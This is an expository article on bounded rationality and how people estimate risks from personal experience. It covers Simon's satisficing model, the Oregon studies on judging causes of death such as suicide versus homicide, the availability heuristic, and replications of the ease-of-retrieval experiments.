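# Bounded Rationality and the Use of Personal Experience in Estimating Risks

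## The problem of judging risks from limited information

People often judge how common or dangerous something is without looking it up. A parent decides quickly, from what they already know, whether a child may cycle to school, and a smoker decides the same way whether to see a doctor about a cough. Bounded rationality is reasonable choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. The American social scientist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s, and psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued since then about whether people who take shortcuts under these limits judge well.

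Do more people in the United States die by suicide or by homicide? Suicide is more common by a wide margin. About 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023 and about 23,000 by homicide, according to *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, 2026), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Suicides also outnumber homicides worldwide. The World Health Organization's *Suicide data* reports 727,000 suicides in 2021, and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that there were roughly 458,000 homicides that year.

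*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that most participants wrongly thought homicide was more common than suicide. In 1974 and 1975, the researchers showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they counted among the best-informed citizens in town. Participants chose the likelier cause in each pair and estimated how many times likelier it was. Suicide killed 12 of every 100,000 residents a year and homicide 9.2, a narrower gap than today's, but only 32% of the students and 30% of the League members chose suicide. On average, the students judged homicide about five times as common as suicide, and the League members about seven times.

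A narrow gap is hard to detect, which partly explains these errors. But about half of the people would have been right by guessing, and more than two thirds chose wrongly, so something that most of them shared must have pointed towards homicide. That influence was still present forty years later. The University of Washington's *Suicide more prevalent than homicide in US* (2018) describes a 2015 web survey in which nearly 4,000 adults ranked the causes of violent death in their own state. Suicide was more common than homicide in all 50 states, but most respondents did not rank it higher.

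### What a person without statistics has to go on

Someone who has never seen the figures can still draw on their own experience, the people they know and the news, but these can suggest opposite answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another 61 students whether anyone they knew had died of each cause, and scored the answers from 1 (no one) to 3 (a close friend or relative). Suicide averaged 1.74 and homicide 1.39. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in the local daily newspaper and found 278 homicides and 29 suicides. Students who thought about people they had known would therefore have leaned, on average, towards the right answer, that suicide is more common, while those who thought about the newspaper would have leaned heavily towards the wrong one.

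News coverage is no more proportionate to deaths today. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared coverage with death certificates for 2023. Homicide's share of *New York Times* coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths in the comparison but 7% of the coverage in the three outlets examined. The study counted articles that mention a cause, which is a cruder measure than the number of deaths reported, but a factor of 43 is large enough to allow for considerable imprecision.

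Newspaper coverage may explain the mistake, but the study behind the 2015 figures did not test this. In *Public perceptions of firearm- and non-firearm-related violent death in the United States*, Morgan, Azrael and Miller start from the idea that people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and that recent experience and media coverage both affect what comes to mind. Their results fit this explanation, but their survey recorded what people believed, not what they remembered when they answered.

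A sample is a part of a population from which someone draws a conclusion about the whole. The people someone has known are a sample, usually a small one. Suppose a woman has known forty people who died, and that those forty were a random draw from the 3.09 million deaths in the United States in 2023. At the official rates, she has about a 38% chance of having known more suicides than homicides, which would correctly suggest that suicide is more common, and about a 15% chance of having known more homicides than suicides. In the remaining 47% of cases the numbers are equal, mostly because both are zero, and she could not tell from her sample which is more common. Assuming a random draw is generous, because the people someone knows tend to share their age, town and income.

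A base rate is how often something occurs in a whole group. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional counts of 3,094,593 deaths in 2025, of which 48,789, or about one in 63, were suicides. Someone who knows only that a stranger died in the United States that year should put the chance of suicide at about one in 63, and should adjust that estimate after learning whether the stranger was 20 or 90.

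Prevalence is the share of a population that has a given trait, illness or behaviour. If 80 of a town's 1,000 residents have diabetes, its prevalence there is 8%. A death is an event rather than a lasting condition, so statisticians count deaths over a period, as in 12 per 100,000 residents a year.

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the information. To answer the opening question, for example, a person could recall everyone they have known who died by suicide or homicide and pick the cause with more deaths. This rule ignores official figures and how unusual the person's acquaintances may be. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a similar case, in which a person judges the risk of heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among acquaintances. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) takes this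 example as the starting point for a more exact rule.

The official figures researchers use to judge people's answers are themselves estimates. WHO estimated suicides in 2021 for 183 countries, but only 86 had death records good enough to use directly. It used models for the other 97, which account for about 61% of the world's suicides. Officials also record some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent, which probably makes the suicide count too low. Correcting this error would not change the conclusion that suicide is more common than homicide, since it would widen the gap. The error matters more when comparing causes with similar death tolls.

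### How common, how likely for oneself, how frightening

"Risk" can mean how often an event happens in a population, how likely it is to happen to a particular person, or how dangerous it feels. People switch between these meanings in conversation, and so do some writers on the subject. To avoid this confusion, the Oregon researchers told participants "We do not mean more likely for you" and asked them to imagine one person picked at random from everybody living in the United States.

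The national frequency of a cause of death can be a poor guide to one person's risk. Fowler and colleagues found that in 2023 the suicide rate was 23.5 per 100,000 for males and 6.1 for females, and reached 53.0 for men aged 85 and over. The homicide rate, by contrast, was highest at ages 20 to 24. Among Black males of all ages it was 50.6, more than double the suicide rate for males as a whole. Suicide is more common than homicide in the fifty states, but in Puerto Rico the homicide rate is twice the suicide rate. A Puerto Rican who judges from local experience that homicide is more common is therefore correct about the island, though not about the fifty states. If a survey does not specify the population, researchers cannot tell whether that answer is an error, because they do not know which population the person had in mind.

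How dangerous a disease feels does not closely follow its actual frequency or people's estimates of that frequency. William Simpson, the medical officer of health for Aberdeen, complained in 1882 that the most dreaded diseases were the least fatal. Measles, whooping cough and scarlet fever killed the most people, yet people thought they did little harm, and Simpson believed they were less dreaded because they were so common. Hertwig and colleagues contrast his view with that of a modern physician, Ronald Glasser, who thinks some threats look harmless because they are relatively rare. Both men were describing how dangerous diseases seem rather than how common people think they are, and both may be right about different diseases.

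Modern surveys often measure worry as well. In one that Our World in Data cites, 33% of American adults who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, against 10% of those who rarely got it. Worried people may also seek out crime news, and the survey cannot show how much of the difference arises this way. This large difference in worry is weaker evidence about how common people think crime is, since a nervous flyer may know that airliners hardly ever crash and still be afraid.

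This distinction determines which evidence is relevant. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, collected replications of the Oregon work and excluded one because its participants had judged their personal risk. He found no consistent evidence that people's estimates of frequency reflect the bias in media coverage. He also warned that this leaves open whether the media distort how risky things feel, since people may form the two judgements in different ways. The news could therefore frighten people without misleading them about death rates.

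### Two meanings of anchoring

In its technical sense, anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number or case considered first. In an example from the Oregon study, Lichtenstein and colleagues told 40 students that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, told another 34 that electrocution killed 1,000, and asked everyone to estimate the yearly deaths from the 40 remaining causes. Students who started from the larger number gave higher average estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. They estimated 8,441 deaths from homicide and 6,675 from suicide, while the other group estimated 3,691 and 3,280. The official figures were about 18,900 homicides and 24,600 suicides, so both groups' estimates were far too low, and both groups wrongly ranked homicide above suicide.

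Both starting numbers were close to the truth, so nobody had misled the students. The difference in their answers most likely came from which of the two accurate figures they had seen. The researchers tentatively attributed it to anchoring. A more charitable possibility is that students who knew little reasonably treated the given figure as a hint about the general size of the answers.

People also use "anchoring" loosely, for someone who starts from their own surroundings and does not adjust enough for how unusual those surroundings are. For example, a man whose friends nearly all smoke may guess that most adults smoke. Experiments with starting numbers are little help in explaining his guess, because no experimenter gave him a number and he may not have adjusted at all. Perhaps he just thought of the people he knows and stopped there. The sections that follow use "anchoring" only in its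 technical sense and describe cases like his as "relying on local information". Local information is what a person has from their own experience, memory and acquaintances, as opposed to population statistics.

News reports are hard to classify under this definition. They are not population statistics, and people may recall a news story about a murder as readily as a murder on their own street. But they know about the murder in the news because an editor chose to report it, not because it happened near them. Researchers disagree about whether people distinguish between these two sources when they judge risks.

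Relying on local information can be seen as sensible, because it takes almost no effort, common events do turn up more often among the people one knows, and few people could name a better method available to them. It can also be seen as a source of systematic error, because what people have seen, heard and remembered differs in regular ways from what happens in the population, so their mistakes do not cancel out when many people make them.

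Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of study can show, so the following sections are organized by method. Theory comes first, with Simon's account of choice under limited information and search. Experiments follow, in which researchers control what people see and can show what changes a judgement, though often with material far from everyday life. Surveys of death rates and common behaviour show how far people's beliefs are from the official figures, but not how people arrived at those beliefs. Model comparison addresses that question by testing which of several possible rules best predicts the answers people gave. Field observation, for instance after floods or illness, records what people do when something is at stake, but belief, fear and money all change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Calculations of accuracy bear most directly on whether a judgement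 should be called an "error", because they compare a person's answer with the best answer anyone could have given from the same information.

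## Simon's theory of choice with limited information and search

Economists of the 1950s commonly explained choices with an idealised "economic man" who knows his options and can work out which he would like best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that living creatures have. The article does not contain the phrase "bounded rationality", which, according to Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) in *Simon's bounded rationality*, Simon first used in print in 1957. Economists took little notice at first. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, found only 35 citations of the 1955 article up to 1969.

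### What economic man has to know

To decide whether a child may cycle to school, economic man would list every way of getting there and every possible outcome of each, from an uneventful ride to a fatal collision. He would value all the outcomes on a single scale, and he would need to know the probability of each outcome for each way of travelling. He would then multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

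Two other classical rules require less. If each option has one certain outcome, he picks the option with the best outcome. If he does not know the probabilities, he can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which economists call the max-min rule. This rule would not help the parent much, since a child can die on the way to school by bicycle, by car or on foot.

Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people can or do make the calculations the classical account requires in choices of any complexity. He relied on everyday observation, which he called "casual empiricism", and ran no experiment. He also admitted that the unconscious mind might be a better decision-maker than the conscious one. Given the lack of evidence, he thought it reasonable to try a different account of how people decide.

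In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced his doubts about the economic theory of choice to a field study he made in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the public works department ran the city's recreation programme together. Their heads seemed to agree about its aims, yet they argued constantly over how to divide the money between maintaining playgrounds and supervising play. Simon's economics textbooks implied that they should move money from one to the other until an extra dollar did as much good in either. They could not, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. The public works administrator thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation administrator thought of it as a place where children could play under adult guidance.

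### How a person with limits chooses

Simon's model keeps some parts of the classical theory. A is the set of all options open to a person, and Å is the smaller set that the person considers. S is the set of possible outcomes, Sₐ is the set of outcomes that option a can lead to, and V(s) is the value of outcome s to the person.

Simon's main simplification was to let V take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. The threshold between them is the aspiration level. In his example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything less as unsatisfactory.

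Simon gave two defenses of this simplification, which looks crude because anyone would rather get $25,000 for a house than $16,000. First, a seller often receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before he hears the next, so he may never have both offers at once. Second, if each extra dollar matters less to him than the one before, a single step at the threshold may approximate his real preferences well enough.

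With two-valued pay-offs, a person can choose in two steps. He picks a set of outcomes S′ that are all satisfactory, then searches for an option a whose possible outcomes Sₐ all lie in S′ (Sₐ ⊆ S′). If he finds one, he is sure of a satisfactory result without estimating any probabilities. Simon added further rules for cases where the search finds no such option or several.

People rarely know in advance which outcomes each option could lead to. In the extreme case, a person starts out thinking that any option could lead to any outcome. Learning more takes effort, but setting a threshold for satisfactory outcomes saves most of it, because he needs to investigate only the options that seem like they might lead to one. Once he finds an option that leads only to satisfactory outcomes, more information cannot improve his choice, because a satisfactory outcome has a value of 1 and no outcome has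 a higher value.

Thresholds also help a person whose goals have no common measure. Simon's example is someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. Economic man must know how much extra salary would make up for a bad climate, but Simon's chooser can set a minimum for each feature and take a job that meets them all.

Simon supposed that people who examine options one after another take the first satisfactory one. He described this procedure in 1955 without naming it, and called it satisficing a year later. The aspiration level can change during the search, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. A person whose standards are too high will therefore usually find something eventually. Simon took the idea of a changing aspiration level from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin and called it a "vague principle".

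A person who finds no acceptable option can lower his standards, or keep them and consider more options. Simon had given students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options given and tried to invent safer ones. In Simon's terms, more persistent people search more for new options and lower their standards less. Artinger and colleagues reduce the basic procedure to three steps. A person sets an aspiration level, searches until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, changes the level and searches again.

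### The chess player

Chess shows how much calculation a threshold can save. A player in the middle of a game who looks ahead eight moves by each side faces about 10²⁴ legal sequences, which implies roughly 32 legal moves a turn. Simon supposed that White, on the 20th move, has in mind some positions around the 30th that he would recognise as clearly won. He picks a move that seems to lead to one of them and works through Black's possible replies. If he finds a reply that lets Black escape, he drops the move and tries another. If every reply leads to a clearly won position, he plays the move without checking whether another would also have won.

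Simon tried this on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Two positions are thin evidence, and they were probably easy ones. Simon (1953), in a draft also called *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, described them as "chess combinations", a term players use for forcing sequences that win something, so each position probably contained a winning line. A position without one would have been harder. But the argument would hold even if the search were much longer, because a player who had to examine a thousand times as many lines would still look at fewer than 100,000 out of 10²⁴.

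The method also depends on the game. It works if a player can recognise a good share of the won positions as won. It would reduce the search less for a beginner, who recognises few of them.

### The house seller

A chess player knows the rules and lacks only the ability to work out their consequences, while the house seller lacks information about future offers. Each day he sets a lowest acceptable price. He takes the best offer above it or, if there is none, keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best policy for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on every future day. This seller should refuse any offer below the price he could expect to get by keeping the house and following the best policy from then on.

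Suppose a seller will get one offer a day for four days, each equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the fourth day. On the last day he has to accept the offer, which averages $15,000, so on the third day he should refuse anything lower than that. Half the time the third day's offer will be higher, averaging $17,500, and otherwise he waits for the last offer, which averages $15,000. Before he sees the third offer, he can therefore expect $16,250, so he should refuse anything lower than that on the second day. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about $16,950 for the first day.

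A seller who knows the range of offers and how likely each is can easily calculate the best acceptance price. Simon pointed out that this amounts to "virtually complete information" about the offers to come, which few sellers have. A seller without it settles for what he called "a more bumbling kind of rationality". He assumes there is some price at which he could certainly sell in the end. Without calculating any probabilities, he starts with a high acceptance price and lowers or raises it in response to the offers he receives, until he accepts one.

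This seller uses a sample of local information, the offers he happens to receive, as a guide to offers he has not seen. In the example above, about one seller in sixteen would get three offers in a row below $14,000, and might well conclude that buyers value his house at less than they do. His neighbour, selling the same kind of house to the same buyers, might get $19,000 on the first day. Neither has reasoned badly, but they have drawn different small samples from the same population. Two people who judge causes of death from the deaths they have known can differ for the same reason.

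A seller can discover and correct some of these errors but not others. If his price is too high, he keeps the house, hears more offers and can discover that he was wrong. If he has lowered his price too far, he sells the house, hears no more offers and never finds out about his mistake.

Good evidence shows that some professionals set prices in this way. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2016 study of the online used-car market in which virtually all dealers started high and cut the price at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer could offer two almost identical cars at different prices because one had been on sale longer. An equilibrium model, in which every seller's price is the best reply to the others', fitted the average price and the spread of prices but did not predict how dealers changed their prices over time. Dealers with more people and more competitors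 nearby waited less before cutting. That makes sense if they are learning from the absence of buyers, because a week without a sale is stronger evidence that the price is too high where more people are looking for cars.

### The surroundings of the chooser

In 1955 Simon concentrated on the person choosing and promised a sequel on the environment, which appeared in 1956. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. The 1956 paper is about a simple organism that has to find what it needs to live. Collins (2012), in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes the later description in Simon's autobiography, in which the organism searches its "life maze" and has several needs that it cannot weigh against each other. Simon wanted to show that quite simple ways of choosing could keep it alive. He compared this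 with natural selection, which in his view favours creatures fit enough to beat their competitors and does not produce the best possible ones.

Whether an animal's search habits are good depends on its surroundings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an animal can see 1,000 new places each time it looks around, and can look 100 times before it starves. If one place in 10,000 holds food, scattered at random, each look has a 9.5% chance of finding some, and the animal starves about once in 22,000 tries. If one place in 100,000 holds food, the same animal with the same habits starves more than a third of the time.

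Simon later compared the chooser's computing ability and the structure of the task to the two blades of a pair of scissors. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, explains the comparison with an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. Ordinary adults can work out every possible line of play in noughts and crosses, so a theory of perfect players and a theory of limited players predict the same moves. Nobody can do this in chess, so there the two theories make different predictions. Predicting whether players' limits will matter therefore requires knowing both their ability and the difficulty of the game. Later researchers called the fit between a heuristic and its environment ecological rationality.

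Callebaut reports that Simon suggested treating long-term memory as part of the environment. On this view, a person wondering whether suicide or homicide is more common searches through remembered deaths much as the seller goes through his offers. Which deaths the person remembers depends on the life they have led and the news they have followed.

### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs?

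In 1961 the economist George Stigler published a theory of search in which someone buying a second-hand car, for example, keeps looking until the expected gain from looking further is less than the cost. Some economists concluded that satisficing is the same thing, since a person who stops at "good enough" may be getting the best result available once the cost of searching is counted. Bendor, who disagreed, called their reasoning a "hallway syllogism", which Callebaut repeats: bounded rationality is essentially satisficing, satisficing is a theory of search with costs, and so bounded rationality is only a small change to the theory of optimal search.

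The objection has some force, because Simon's own appendix shows that the best policy can be a threshold, and mathematicians have since found other cases. In one that Artinger and colleagues describe, a person sees job candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the best one. Their best chance is to pass over the first 37% and then take the first candidate who is better than all of those. So seeing someone stop at a threshold does not show whether they calculated the threshold. A falling threshold does not show this either, since the fully informed seller with four days to sell also lowers his price, from $16,950 to $16,250 to $15,000, as his deadline approaches.

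The two accounts differ over where the threshold comes from. Simon had already written in 1955 that the chooser "does not in general know these costs". To stop at the best moment, a car buyer must know how much prices vary among the dealers he has not visited, which is one of the things he is visiting dealers to find out. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that theories like Stigler's leave the chooser with even more to compute, because he must also work out the value of better information. The economist Sidney Winter had made the related point in 1964 that deciding how long to search itself takes information and calculation, and so does deciding how much effort to spend on that decision. At some point the person has to stop without having calculated that it was the right time.

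Simon conceded that an aspiration level that keeps adjusting might eventually settle at the level a theory of optimal search would set. This seems plausible for a dealer who sells hundreds of cars a year. But most people sell very few houses, and someone who forms a view about a rare cause of death may never learn whether it was right.

If theorists can set the aspiration level anywhere, they can use satisficing to explain almost any choice afterwards. Giarlotta and Petralia note that the meaning of the term depends so heavily on context that it may be unclear what would refute the theory. Theorists who assume people optimise can do something similar by adding costs until their model fits. A fairer test is to observe how people search and see which model better predicts what they do. Artinger and colleagues report two such studies. In a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, participants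 had to work out the value of each option from a set of numbers and could show at any moment which option they preferred. They moved to better options as they searched and stopped once an option exceeded some level. In a 2012 study, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tracked people's eyes while they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate threshold for each feature predicted the data much better than an expected utility model, in which people weigh all the features together.

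These results support satisficing as a description of how people choose among a few options in front of them, but they do not establish whether it leads to good outcomes.

### Two traditions of later research

Artinger and colleagues argue that researchers have reached opposite conclusions about how well satisficing works because they have studied different situations. Some study choice under risk, where the chooser knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. These researchers usually add an aspiration level to the classical theory. They can calculate the best choice, and satisficing typically falls short of it.

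Other researchers study uncertainty, where nobody can list in advance everything that might happen, and intractable problems such as chess, where a best choice exists but no one can compute it. Without a known best answer, they compare strategies with one another on new cases. Simple rules often do well. For example, many marketing managers predict that customers will buy again if they have bought something within a certain number of days. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim tried to show that a statistical model could do better, but they found with data from three industries that the managers' rule predicted as well or better.

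The research traditions on risk and uncertainty begin with Simon's two house sellers. One seller knows the distribution of offers and so faces risk, while the bumbling seller does not know it and faces uncertainty.

Gerd Gigerenzer, who has led much of the work on uncertainty, is one of the three reviewers. The review is less sympathetic to Kahneman and Tversky. It portrays them as keeping the classical standard of rationality and blaming people's minds when behaviour departs from it, whereas Simon insisted that "bounded rationality is not irrationality". Simon was more welcoming of their work in his 1978 Nobel lecture, where he listed their experiments, along with a study of who buys flood insurance, among the most convincing refutations of expected utility theory.

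Questions about death rates do not fit neatly into either tradition. Officials have counted the deaths, so there is a right answer, as there is under risk. But the students in the Oregon study did not have the figures and had to infer the answer from what they knew. Artinger and colleagues classify similar tasks, such as judging which of two houses is better from their price and size, as decisions under uncertainty. A researcher who compares a student's answer with the death records may therefore grade it differently from one who compares it with what the student could have known.

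### What Simon's model leaves open

The parent deciding about the bicycle cannot follow Simon's two-step rule literally. Cycling could end in a fatal collision, which is not satisfactory, so the rule would forbid it, along with driving and walking. To use the rule, the parent has to ignore unlikely outcomes or estimate how likely they are. Simon's 1953 draft included a rule that allowed for estimates, under which a person accepts an option if the combined probability of its unsatisfactory outcomes is below some small limit. He left this rule out of the 1955 article. Even with it, the parent would still have needed some way to estimate the probability.

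Simon could explain why people stop searching and why they consider few options, but not which options or memories come first. He said so about chess players who have more than one winning move, writing that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". This gap does not matter for the house seller, because the buyers decide the order of offers, but it matters a great deal for someone searching their memory, since a person who stops early will judge by whatever came to mind first.

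Simon came closest to the subject of personal experience in a 1958 study with Dearborn, which he described in his Nobel lecture. They looked at how executives understood a business case. The sales and accounting executives thought that the company's main problem was sales, while the manufacturing executives thought that it was internal organisation. Their own work had shaped what they noticed. But the executives were naming a problem, not estimating how often anything happened.

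Tversky and Kahneman, not Simon, proposed the availability heuristic in the 1970s, and they did not begin to relate their work to his until 1981, according to Artinger and colleagues. The heuristic is a way of estimating frequency from memory, which Simon's model does not include.

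## Laboratory experiments on recall and starting numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, defined the availability heuristic as estimating frequency or probability by how easily instances come to mind. For example, someone estimating how common divorce is in their town may think of divorces among people they know, and conclude that it is common if several come to mind quickly.

The paper opens with a reason to expect the heuristic to work. People remember things better when they meet them more often, so frequent events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, and ease of recall is a useful sign of frequency. Tversky and Kahneman expected errors where something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes instances easy to recall.

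The heuristic also requires people to know how easily they can recall something. To test this, the researchers gave 28 people categories such as flowers and Russian novelists. For some categories, participants had seven seconds to guess how many examples they could name in two minutes. For others, they had two minutes to name examples. Across 16 categories, the average guess and the average number named had a correlation of 0.93. Participants knew which lists would be long, but they guessed too low for the longest, four-legged animals (19 guessed, about 24 named), and too high for the shortest, cities beginning with F (7 guessed, about 4 named).

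### Letters and famous names

It is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as their third letter, such as "ask" and "bike". Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter in English words of three or more letters. All five are more common in the third position, and K is about twice as common there. But 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version of the task, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

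The researchers also played recorded lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon or Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 86 listeners wrote down all the names they could remember, and 99 others judged whether their list had contained more men or more women. The first group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. In the second group, 80 people wrongly thought that the sex with the very famous names was more numerous.

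A general tendency to overestimate the number of men or women cannot explain this result, because the famous people were men on half the lists and women on the other half. Fame caused the error, probably because famous names were easier to recall. But no listener both recalled names and judged a list, so the study cannot show that the people who remembered more famous names were the ones who misjudged the list. It also cannot show how large the error was, because the true numbers of men and women differed by only one and listeners did not estimate them.

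Another of the 1973 studies suggests that the error can be small. People heard 16 pairs of personality traits, each between one and four times. Some pairs were related, such as "kind" and "honest", and others were unrelated, such as "nervous" and "gentle". When the researchers supplied the first trait, 62 listeners recalled the second for 41% of the related pairs and 19% of the unrelated ones. Another 73 listeners judged how often they had heard each pair. Their answers were generally accurate, with a slight but consistent bias towards the related pairs.

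### The number of memories or the feeling of ease

A listener who recalls 12 famous names and 8 others could compare the two totals or notice that the famous names came to mind more easily. Either would lead to the same wrong answer. Tversky and Kahneman's text supports both readings. They measured availability by the number of instances people produced, but also wrote that people can judge availability without recalling any, just as someone can judge how hard a puzzle is without solving it.

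Someone who judges a risk from experience by counting remembered cases is using a sample of relevant facts, though the sample may be biased. Judging by ease of recall, meaning how easy or hard it feels to bring cases to mind, relies instead on a sensation that tiredness or a noisy room could change. The psychologist Shelley Taylor pointed out in 1982 that the availability heuristic would be rather trivial if it meant counting cases, because people always judge from what comes to mind.

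In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1990, published as a journal article in 1991), Schwarz, Bless and colleagues described an experiment in which recalling more examples was also harder. They asked 40 female students at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved assertively, or 6 or 12 when they had behaved unassertively. In earlier trials, most people had easily thought of 8 or 9 examples but had struggled to get past 10. The students then rated themselves on three 10-point scales. A student who had listed 12 assertive acts had more evidence that she was assertive than one who had listed 6, but she had also found the evidence harder to produce.

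Students who listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive (5.2) than those who listed six (6.3). Students who listed 12 unassertive acts rated themselves as more assertive (6.2) than those who listed six (5.2). The researchers concluded that people who struggle to think of examples of a trait infer that they must not have it. With nine or ten students in each group, the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant in a second experiment with 158 students, though the differences were smaller, at about half a point on a nine-point scale. To check whether students asked for 12 examples had listed weaker ones, the researchers had two judges rate the last examples on a sample of the lists. The judges rated those on the longer lists as at least as strong.

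In the third experiment, 78 students listened to meditation music while they recalled their examples. The researchers told them that the music made certain kinds of memory easier to recall. When the students could not attribute the ease or difficulty they felt to the music, the original pattern returned, and those who listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves lower (4.5) than those who listed six (5.6). When they could attribute the feeling to the music, the order reversed (4.8 against 3.9), perhaps because they relied on the number of examples instead. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the feeling itself matters. But the groups were again small, and the students in this experiment did not find 12 examples reliably harder to produce than six.

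The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study in which Rothman and Schwarz applied the method to health. They asked people to recall three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. People with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight than after recalling three. If this is right, a doctor who asks a patient to list every bad habit may leave the patient feeling safer.

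Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) report in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* that people with a family history showed the opposite pattern. *Experiential and contextual heuristics in frequency judgement*, a survey of the early findings, presents an explanation common at the time, that people rely on ease of recall when they have little motivation to think hard and otherwise on what they have recalled.

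### Replications of the twelve-examples experiment

Weingarten and Hutchinson combined 263 studies in which people listed few or many examples and then made a judgement. In the studies that followed the standard design, the average effect was a correlation of 0.25, or a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so this average was probably too high. Two statistical corrections for this reduced the correlation to 0.16 and 0.19, or about a third and two fifths of a standard deviation. In studies that also asked people how difficult the task felt, that feeling accounted for between a third and a half of the effect.

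The meta-analysis supports some parts of the theory and contradicts others. The effect shrank or reversed when people could blame their difficulty on something irrelevant, as in the music experiment. It was also smaller among people who already had firm opinions and when researchers induced people to think more carefully. But it was slightly larger when the subject mattered more to people personally, which does not fit the explanation for the heart disease study. The theory also implied that ease would matter most when people recalled facts about themselves, since their feelings should be most informative there. In the standard design, however, the effect was smaller for such facts.

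Two large attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment have failed. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a post on the Replication Index blog, describes a 2019 project in which Yeager and colleagues repeated several classic experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. The assertiveness study was the only one that did not replicate. In 2021, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 participants and found no evidence of an effect on people's ratings. They also ran three studies, with about 1,000 participants, on whether ease of recall affects how confident eyewitnesses feel, and found no effect. In three of their four studies, participants found the longer task harder, but this did not change their judgements.

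Chance is unlikely to explain a failure of this size. If the true correlation were 0.16, the lower of the two corrected estimates, a study of 661 people would detect it about 98% of the time. The original experiment with 40 students would have detected even the uncorrected effect only about one time in three. The large replications are therefore better evidence about assertiveness than an average of many small studies on different subjects, though that average may still be right about some of the other subjects.

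These failures do not show that people count their memories instead. People who counted would rate themselves as more assertive after recalling 12 examples than after six, and Groncki and colleagues did not find that either. The two influences may have cancelled out, or most people may already have a settled view of their assertiveness that a few more examples do not change. People usually have much less settled views about rare diseases, so the result may not apply to judgments about those diseases.

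### Two ways to measure ease, and a third explanation

Researchers can time how long people take to recall an event instead of asking them how hard it felt. *I did it before, so I can do it again(?)*, a study of how people predict their own success, describes an experiment in which MacLeod and Campbell timed people as they recalled an occasion when some event had happened to them, and asked how likely it was to happen again within six months. People who took longer to recall an occasion thought another was less likely. This fits the availability heuristic, but it does not show that the speed of recall caused the judgement, because people who have experienced an event often will recall an instance sooner and also have good reason to expect another.

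In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) measured how many words people recalled, and how quickly, in the letter-position task that had made the availability heuristic famous. The earlier letter result puzzled them because other research had found that people judge the relative frequency of familiar events quite well. They tested 13 letters in German, including vowels, and compared the first position in a word with the second.

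The researchers first tested what availability would predict. They gave 131 students ten seconds at a time to write down words with a certain letter in the first or second position. For the typical letter, about 60% of the words they wrote had the letter first. Another 20 students said one such word as fast as possible, and they were usually quicker when the letter came first. No letter fell below 50% on either measure, so people who judged by number or speed should not have judged any letter to be more common in second position. In German texts, however, the true proportion of first positions ranges from about 10% for C to 99% for G.

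The researchers then asked 114 students in Salzburg to judge eight letters each, and 390 students in Munich to judge one letter each. The answers followed the true order of the letters but were squeezed towards the middle. A simple formula predicted them:

estimate = true percentage − 0.7 × (true percentage − 50)

R comes first about 20% of the time, so the formula gives an estimate of 41%. G comes first 98.9% of the time, and the formula gives about 65%. The factor of 0.7 came from a 1953 study of letter frequencies, so the researchers had not chosen it to suit their own data. This narrowing of the range is regression toward the mean, the tendency of noisy estimates to lie closer to the average than the true values do. The guesses about four-legged animals and cities beginning with F followed the same pattern.

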